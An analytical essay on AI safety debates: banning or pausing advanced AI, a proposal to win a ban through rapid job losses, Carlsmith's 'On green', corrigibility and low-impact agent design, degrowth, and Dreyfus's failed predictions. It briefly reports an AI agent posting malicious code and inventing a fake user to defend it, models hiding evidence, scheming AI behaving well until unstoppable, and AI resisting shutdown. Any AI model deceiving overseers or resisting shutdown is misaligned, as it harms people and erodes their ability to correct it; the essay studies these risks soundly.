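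Holding AI at a plateau has an advantage over trying to align AI that keeps getting stronger. An alignment method has to work on each new model, including models that can outwit their testers, while a ban on stronger AI only has to keep AI at a level that people already know how to handle. A later generation could also lift a ban it considered mistaken, but nobody could reverse an extinction.

Natural risks give little reason to hurry. Cremer and Kemp cite a best guess of at most 0.05% per century for the risk of extinction from natural causes. At that rate, waiting 10,000 years would carry a risk of about 5%. The dangers people have already created, such as nuclear weapons, are a better reason to want more advanced technology, but it isn't obvious that a superintelligence is the safest way to deal with them.

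A ban on advanced AI would harm people who are alive now or will be soon. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If advanced AI would cure most diseases, a century without it would mean billions of early deaths, and lifting the ban later would not help the people who had died. More limited systems such as AlphaFold could still speed up medical research, so a well-designed ban would cause fewer early deaths than a ban on all new AI, but nobody knows how many it would cause.

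Someone who also counts the happy lives that advanced technology might make possible will think a permanent plateau is far worse. Cremer and Kemp object that Bostrom's definition puts a billion years of fair and sustainable life without much new technology in the same category as extinction. Most people would surely see a difference between the two. A person can regret that humanity never settled other galaxies without thinking it a catastrophe for the people who remained on Earth.

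A plateau is also unlikely to last forever. If a ban has a 1% chance of collapsing each year, it has about an even chance of surviving for 69 years. That would be enough time for a great deal of safety research, but if the ban also prevented alignment research, people could face the same danger later with no better idea of what to do. Sterri and Skjelbred agree that reliable alignment would be much better than a permanent ban.

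### Could workers bring about a ban?

A ban needs somebody powerful to demand it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne suggest letting AI accidents happen and using them to win support for a ban. Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that letting people come to serious harm for this purpose is permissible, or that it would work. A company can call a small accident a glitch, a large one may come too late, and a scheming AI might behave perfectly until nobody can stop it.

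They would rely on job losses instead. If AI replaced workers quickly in many countries, unions and other labour movements could demand an international ban on frontier AI research. Small businesses threatened by automation might join them. These groups have far more members than AI safety organisations, and unemployment is harder to dismiss as a glitch. The job losses would have to come quickly, because if they came slowly, governments could calm discontent with small concessions, and workers might blame themselves for not having retrained.

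This leads Sterri and Skjelbred to the disturbing suggestion that people who want a ban might, in the short run, have to support faster automation and oppose measures that soften its effects, such as a basic income and stronger job protection. They admit that mass unemployment could also help an authoritarian movement take power, increase the risk of war and leave more skilled people willing to misuse AI.

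Sterri and Skjelbred defend the plan as less objectionable than making use of accidents, because most people accept that a firm may replace workers with machines. But people accept this largely because automation makes nearly everyone better off in the long run, and a ban on advanced AI would give up much of that benefit. A firm that automates to save money would also be no worse off if its former employees all found better jobs the next day, whereas the plan needs them to suffer and become angry. It also depends on deceiving them. Some of its supporters would speed up automation while others organised the victims, and Sterri and Skjelbred concede that the plan might fail if the public found out.

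There is also a practical difficulty. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about gradual disempowerment, workers will get angrier as AI takes more jobs, but their strikes will have less effect. Speeding up automation would leave them less time to act between becoming angry and becoming powerless. The Luddites, whom Sterri and Skjelbred mention, were angry about machines, but the British government sent some 12,000 soldiers against them and the machines remained in use.

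Sterri and Skjelbred allow that workers might organise because they expect to lose their jobs. That version of the plan requires no cruelty or secrecy. American dockworkers went on strike in October 2024, while the ports still needed them, and early the next year they won a six-year contract that keeps out fully automated equipment. But the contract covers cranes on the East and Gulf coasts and doesn't prevent anyone from designing better ones. A union that wanted to stop AI research would have to persuade its members to strike over work done in somebody else's laboratory.

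## Where have alignment researchers dismissed these critics too quickly?

Sterri and Skjelbred look to trade unions for allies against advanced AI. Critics of technology have had a cool reception in AI safety, even though they might seem more natural allies for people who fear AI. Much of the evidence for this comes from LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two websites where people in the field argue in public. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do as much good as possible through evidence and calculation, and it has funded a lot of AI safety research. Users of these sites don't speak for every alignment researcher, but they give reasons that seldom appear in journal articles.

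### What Carlsmith calls green

In *On green*, Carlsmith (2024) describes the gap from inside the field. He uses five colours from the card game *Magic: The Gathering* to describe what drives people: white for morality, blue for knowledge, black for power, red for passion, and green for nature, tradition and a willingness to let things be. His example of green is Ogion, a wizard in Ursula Le Guin's *A Wizard of Earthsea* who once prevented an earthquake but doesn't use magic to keep off the rain.

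Carlsmith thinks effective altruists are mostly white, blue and black, and the rationalists of LessWrong mostly blue and black. He worries that both groups are so opposed to green that they can't see what wisdom it has, which he calls green-blindness. He shares many of their objections to green. Its vision of the future seems too modest to him, and he asks whether people who accept death as natural can explain why curing cancer is all right. But he also notices that the AI these groups fear has very little green in it. It spreads like an invasive species and replaces everything else with the one thing it optimizes for.

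Some alignment researchers have tried to design AI that behaves better. Work on corrigibility aims at systems that let people correct them or switch them off. Work on low-impact agents aims at systems that do a job while changing little else. Carlsmith sees both as attempts to turn green into mathematics. A design that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2020 under the name "conservative agency" fits this description well:

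score = reward − *λ* × average change in the ability to reach other goals

The designers choose *λ*, the weight of the penalty, and measure the change against what would happen if the system did nothing. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 10 for fetching a parcel by a short route on which it breaks a vase, or 9 for taking a detour. Breaking the vase changes the robot's ability to reach other goals by 0.5 on average, and taking the detour changes it by 0.1. If *λ* is 5, the short route scores 7.5 and the detour 8.5, so the robot takes the detour, though nobody told it that vases matter. If *λ* is 1, the scores are 9.5 and 8.9, so it takes the short route and breaks the vase.

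Unlike an ordinary maximiser, this formula gives special weight to the world as it already is. It also has green's main weakness, because the world as it is may be bad. Some earlier designs compared the world with one in which the system had never acted, so a system could earn its reward by curing a patient and then reduce its penalty by letting him die anyway. Turner's design avoids this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment.

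Yudkowsky has largely given up on corrigibility because he expects capable systems with almost any goal to resist being switched off. Carlsmith accepts that green may turn out to be incoherent, but he thinks Yudkowsky reads too much into MIRI's failure to find a formula for it. This seems right, since a few people working for a few years could easily have missed one. Researchers who reject green as sentimental may be rejecting a quality they would want their AI to have.

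### A reader who changed half his mind

In a review of Carlsmith's essay, the alignment researcher John Wentworth recalled that his first reaction was "Screw Green". After rereading it a year later, he suspects that people who feel a deep connection to forests or the universe are feeling the warmth that most people feel towards their families, which scientists associate with the hormone oxytocin. He thinks he probably can't feel it himself, for genetic reasons. He now accepts that many people value green for its own sake, and he doesn't want to argue with what people want.

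He still doubts that green helps anyone reach other goals. He argues that human brains are fairly good at working out what is useful, and that evolution probably added oxytocin to make babies appealing, so it would be odd if the hormone also happened to correct errors of judgement. Another reader had evidence against his explanation. As a child, this reader felt guilty about eating frozen peas because they might have grown into plants, yet still disliked green when reading the essay.

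A better objection to Wentworth is that restraint helps people who are unaware of what they don't know. One reader mentioned China's 1958 campaign against sparrows, which officials considered pests because they ate grain. The sparrows had also been eating insects, which then multiplied and damaged crops during a famine. Wentworth could rightly reply that the officials needed better ecology, but they didn't realise they needed it. A habit of leaving alone what one doesn't understand gives some protection against unforeseen mistakes. Taylor's quantiliser gives a machine similar protection.

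Other reviewers disagreed about whether the essay was worth the time. One said it revealed a blind spot in thinking about AI risk. Another found it frustrating, reread Carlsmith's whole series to be fair to him, and decided that a few paragraphs could have made the same points.

### Coal scrubbers and utopias

Scott Alexander once remarked that it was odd for AI safety researchers to belong to the same community as the people building more powerful AI, when environmentalists and oil companies don't share one. AI Impacts' *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* argues that the two AI groups share a community because both want a technological utopia and think the best tool for building it is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly everything people can. They disagree mainly about how hard AGI will be to align.

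The essay divides environmentalists into three groups. Degrowth supporters reject abundant energy. Supporters of alternative energy want it from sources other than fossil fuels. The third group accepts fossil fuels and tries to make them cleaner, for instance by removing sulphur from coal smoke. AI Impacts compares AI safety researchers to this last group. It would like more people who want progress but refuse to assume that AGI is inevitable, and who would work directly on diseases or space travel.

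The comparison fits very well with the history of RLHF and of laboratories founded for safety. It fits the field less well now that Bengio is trying to build AI without goals and more than a thousand employees of AI companies have asked for help in slowing down. But Amodei, who also wants to slow down, still thinks stopping AI is undesirable, so the shared belief has hardly disappeared.

The essay itself dismisses degrowth too quickly. It describes the aim as a "Return to Nature" and doubts that most supporters recognise how much suffering it would cause, without citing any of them. A reader objected that degrowth researchers are acutely aware of this problem, and published research supports the objection. In 2020 Joel Millward-Hopkins and colleagues calculated that the whole population of 2050 could have a decent life, including food, heating, health care and schooling, on about 60% less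 energy than people used when the study came out. Critics who read the research could challenge its assumptions of excellent technology, near-equality and about 15 square metres of housing per person, which many people in rich countries would call hardship.

In a reply to *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* on LessWrong, another reader rejected degrowth for energy but supported something like it for AI. The reader argued that billions of people now depend on abundant energy and would die without it, whereas AI is new enough to do without. That is a good argument for deciding early, because it weakens as people come to depend on AI, as when a hospital lets its radiologists go because software can read the scans.

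### Is a pause on AI a kind of degrowth?

One member of the Effective Altruism Forum wrote that people who worry about AI dislike hearing that its development is good and that nobody can stop it anyway, yet effective altruists say exactly the same about economic growth. A search of the forum found 22 results for "degrowth" and 5,287 for "AI".

Some of the replies were good. One pointed out that two arguments can have the same form even if the premises are true in one and false in the other. That's true, but the original complaint was that nobody had checked the premises for degrowth. Another reply did compare them, arguing that climate change is very unlikely to kill everyone, while AI might. It added that a pause asks people only to forgo future gains, while degrowth would take away things they already have, which people resent much more. Others mentioned articles against degrowth. The member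 who had complained then found two sympathetic pieces on the forum, one of which had won a prize there, so effective altruists hadn't ignored the subject completely.

A weaker reply was that an equal share of world income would give each person $10,000 a year, which is below the American poverty line. But that line depends on household size. In 2023 it was $30,000 for a family of four, or $7,500 each. Prices are also lower in poor countries, and after adjusting for this, the average world income is a little over $20,000. Degrowth supporters also generally want poor countries to keep growing. Still, $20,000 is less than a third of the American average, so anyone who wants both global equality and a smaller world economy should tell Americans how much they would lose.

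*AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, another post on the forum, accepts the link between the two causes and uses it to argue against a pause. If AI can replace human labour, simple models predict that economies will grow about ten times as fast, with AI driving nearly all of the growth. On this view, pausing AI today would be like pausing electricity in 1880.

Supporters of a pause can answer that electricity never threatened to kill everyone, and that people would keep getting richer at the usual pace, which isn't degrowth. But a long pause might cost more than most degrowth plans. An economy that grows by 2% a year is about 1.5 times as large after 20 years, while one that grows by 20% a year is 38 times as large. If the models that predict such fast growth from AI are right, someone who wants to stop AI for decades has accepted the main idea of post-growth economics, that a rich society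 can reasonably turn down a lot of extra income. Effective altruists who support such a pause have less reason than they may think to find degrowth absurd.

### Good and bad reasons for not listening

The complaint that these critics write obscurely does little to answer their arguments or discredit them, though it has some basis. Heidegger wrote in 1929 that "the nothing itself noths", a line that Thomson needs a long footnote to explain. A busy engineer can reasonably read a summary instead. Obscurity also lets a philosopher's defenders say that every critic has misunderstood him. But some of Heidegger's claims can be put in plain words, such as the claim that people who dam a river come to see it as a supply of power, and those deserve an answer. AI safety writers are also more patient with difficult writing by their own side. Alexander built his argument about competition around a poem,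 and Yudkowsky wrote a fantasy story in which a Lord of Dark turns out to be good.

Another complaint is that the critics' advice is impossible to follow. That is true of much of Heidegger, but he could still be right about the problem, just as an inspector can be right that a bridge is unsafe without knowing how to design a new one. O'Neill and colleagues propose caps on computing that a government could write into law, so the complaint doesn't apply to them. Criticism can also become useful later. Thomson mentions the computer scientist Terry Winograd, who was influenced by a Heideggerian critic of AI and later taught Larry Page, a founder of Google.

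The charge of confusing the natural with the good is a sound reply to critics who actually argue that something is good because it is natural. Carlsmith gives the example of ants that steal the young of another species and raise them as workers. Nature contains so many different things that people can't learn from it which of them to copy, and cutting down a redwood is as natural as sparing it. He replies that even those who distrust nature most still trust one part of it, their own sense of what matters, which evolution produced. His reply shows that everyone has to start by trusting something, but it gives no reason to start by valuing redwoods.

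Most of the critics, however, don't rely on nature in this way. Illich praised the telephone. O'Neill and colleagues base their limits on what people need and what the planet can bear. Even Heidegger's old windmill is a machine, and he prefers it to a power station because of how it uses the wind. Yudkowsky's story contains a better objection. In it, wizards talk about the balance of nature while people starve, and the Lord of Dark says they bring it up only when they don't want to bother helping. Anyone who recommends restraint should be able to say who will be worse off because of it.

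The environmental movement's record is a fair reason for caution. Greenpeace has opposed Golden Rice for more than twenty years, although scientists developed it to prevent a vitamin deficiency that blinds and kills young children. In 2016 the American National Academies reviewed the evidence and found no sign that genetically modified crops were riskier to eat than ordinary ones. Some figures in *The Limits to Growth* (1972) have also aged badly. One table showed known copper reserves lasting 21 years if use kept growing at the same rate, or 48 years if reserves were five times as large. Both periods have passed, and known reserves are now about three times as large as in 1972, even though people have since mined more than twice the amount known then.

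A record like this is a reason to check environmentalists' figures and to give their hunches less weight, but it can't settle a question that people can check directly. The record should also include the successes, such as the campaign against CFCs. It has little bearing on Ellul, whose argument about competition doesn't depend on how much copper there is.

Ellul refused to learn anything from Heidegger because of his Nazism. Heidegger's Nazism is a very good reason to distrust his political judgement. According to Thomson, he opposed the Nazis' biological racism but hoped, rather megalomaniacally, to lead their revolution towards his own philosophy. His private notebooks also contain antisemitic passages. His arguments for political conclusions therefore deserve close scrutiny, but readers can judge his account of the Rhine by looking at rivers and the people who manage them. Similarly,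 the fact that a terrorist borrowed from Ellul's reasoning does not count against it.

### What computers couldn't do

The best reason to distrust these critics is that Hubert Dreyfus, a follower of Heidegger, made testable predictions about AI, and the most important ones failed. Dreyfus was a philosopher at MIT when the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, asked him to assess the field. *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) compared AI researchers to alchemists. Like Heidegger and the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, Dreyfus thought people cope with the world mainly through skill and a feel for the situation and seldom by following rules.

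He listed three things people do that he thought digital computers could not: stay dimly aware of things at the edge of their attention, tell the essential from the accidental, and tolerate ambiguity. Simple games require none of these, so he expected computers to manage them. He thought major progress on harder tasks, such as translation and expert chess, would require "computers of an entirely different sort", of which the human brain was the only prototype.

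One of Dreyfus's examples was betting on horses. A bettor usually considers the horse's age, its jockey and its past results. But the horse might be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey might just have had a fight with the owner, and the list of facts that could matter never ends. Dreyfus argued that a machine would never finish examining all of them, and that if it ignored some, it would sometimes do worse than an intelligent person.

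Dreyfus was right about a lot. He noticed that early successes in AI led to grand promises and then to unexpected difficulties. Herbert Simon, the economist who introduced satisficing, had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and it took forty. Dreyfus also saw that programs built on explicit rules would struggle with context. Cyc, a project begun in 1984 to write down common sense by hand, collected millions of statements without coming close to ordinary understanding. In *AI prediction case study 2* (2013), Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh called Dreyfus's paper famously combative. They considered him an intelligent outsider with no expertise in AI, and were all the more impressed by how much he had foreseen.

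AI researchers didn't receive Hubert Dreyfus well. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Seymour Papert (1968) wrote that Dreyfus had revived an old game of inventing "curious arguments" about AI. Papert answered him in detail, but also spent a chapter titled "Liars?" defending Herbert Simon's honesty. In 1967 an MIT program called Mac Hack beat Dreyfus at chess, to the delight of his opponents. Dreyfus was a weak player, so the game proved very little about whether a computer could beat a strong one. Joseph Weizenbaum, who had written an early chatbot, recalled being the only AI researcher willing to be seen eating lunch with Dreyfus.

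Dreyfus was still wrong in his larger claim. He suspected in 1965 that AI was already close to its limit, but computers can now do both of the hard tasks he named. They beat every grandmaster at chess and translate fluently between dozens of languages. AI agents now read the literature, choose experiments and decide which results matter. Their misbehaviour is also evidence against him, because the agent that posted malicious code on GitHub and then invented a second user to defend it had to work out what was essential in an unfamiliar situation and how a stranger would react.

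His argument about the horse race fails because it assumes that a machine must handle each fact as a separate, explicit item. For each word it reads, a modern language model instead scores how relevant the earlier words are and converts the scores into weights, using the same exponential formula that turns ratings into probabilities in RLHF. If "jockey" scores 5, "owner" 1 and "the" 0, then "jockey" gets about 98% of the weight and the other two share the rest. Every word gets some weight, but most get very little. Training sets the scores, so nobody has to list the facts that might matter. The model will still sometimes miss a relevant fact like the goldenrod, as would most people at the racetrack.

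A defender could say that neural networks are the different sort of computer Dreyfus was waiting for, because the brain inspired them. Thomson goes further and credits Dreyfus's criticism with helping to inspire deep learning, the method behind today's models. They have a point, since learning from examples is much closer to Dreyfus's picture of human skill than following rules is. But researchers had built neural networks in the 1950s, before Dreyfus wrote, and today's networks run on digital chips. Dreyfus had admitted that a digital computer could in principle simulate a brain. He dismissed the possibility because nobody knew the necessary equations and the calculation would take too long, mistaking the ignorance and slow machines of 1965 for lasting limits.

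### The same mistake sixty years later

Thomson wrote in 2025 that genuine AI was extremely unlikely to arrive soon. He argued that people who expect it treat intelligence as a quantity that grows with the number and speed of connections, whereas human thought takes many forms and depends on caring about things. He had also tried ChatGPT-4 on subjects he knew well and often found its answers superficial or false.

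If "genuine" means able to do difficult intellectual work, this forecast proved wrong within two years. If it means conscious, Thomson may still be right, but that wouldn't make AI safe, because an AI doesn't have to care about anything to break into a computer. Like Dreyfus, he inferred what machines couldn't do from a theory of what people are, and he cited the faults of one early system as support.

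Thomson also wrote that there was no evidence of AIs choosing their own ends, a claim that has held up better. The agent on GitHub, for example, was trying to complete a challenge that people had set. The problem in that case was the means it used, and Thomson allowed that an AI might find surprising means to the ends it was given. He attributed the popularity of stories about AI catastrophe partly to a "nihilistic hunger for nothingness". That might be true of some film-goers, but it doesn't address the concerns of an engineer who has watched a model hide evidence, and it resembles the way some people dismiss Heidegger.

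Thomson's forecast about driverless cars was much better. Some experts thought wider adoption was decades away, but he expected wealthy cities to have the cars within a few years, and companies now run driverless taxis in several American and Chinese cities.

These errors don't refute everything Heidegger influenced. Dreyfus relied mainly on Heidegger's early work about everyday skill, while Heidegger's argument about enframing came decades later and doesn't depend on computers failing. Heidegger feared that calculation would succeed so well that people would forget any other way of thinking, and better AI makes that fear more reasonable. Ellul never expected machines to stay weak, and O'Neill and colleagues overstate how fast AI is improving, which is the opposite mistake.

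The errors do matter when a critic uses philosophy to predict what AI will be unable to do. Taking such a prediction seriously is much more dangerous now than it was in Dreyfus's day. Believing him in 1965 might have led a government to cut a research budget too early, while a government that believed Thomson in 2025 might have seen little need to test whether AI agents could deceive the people supervising them.
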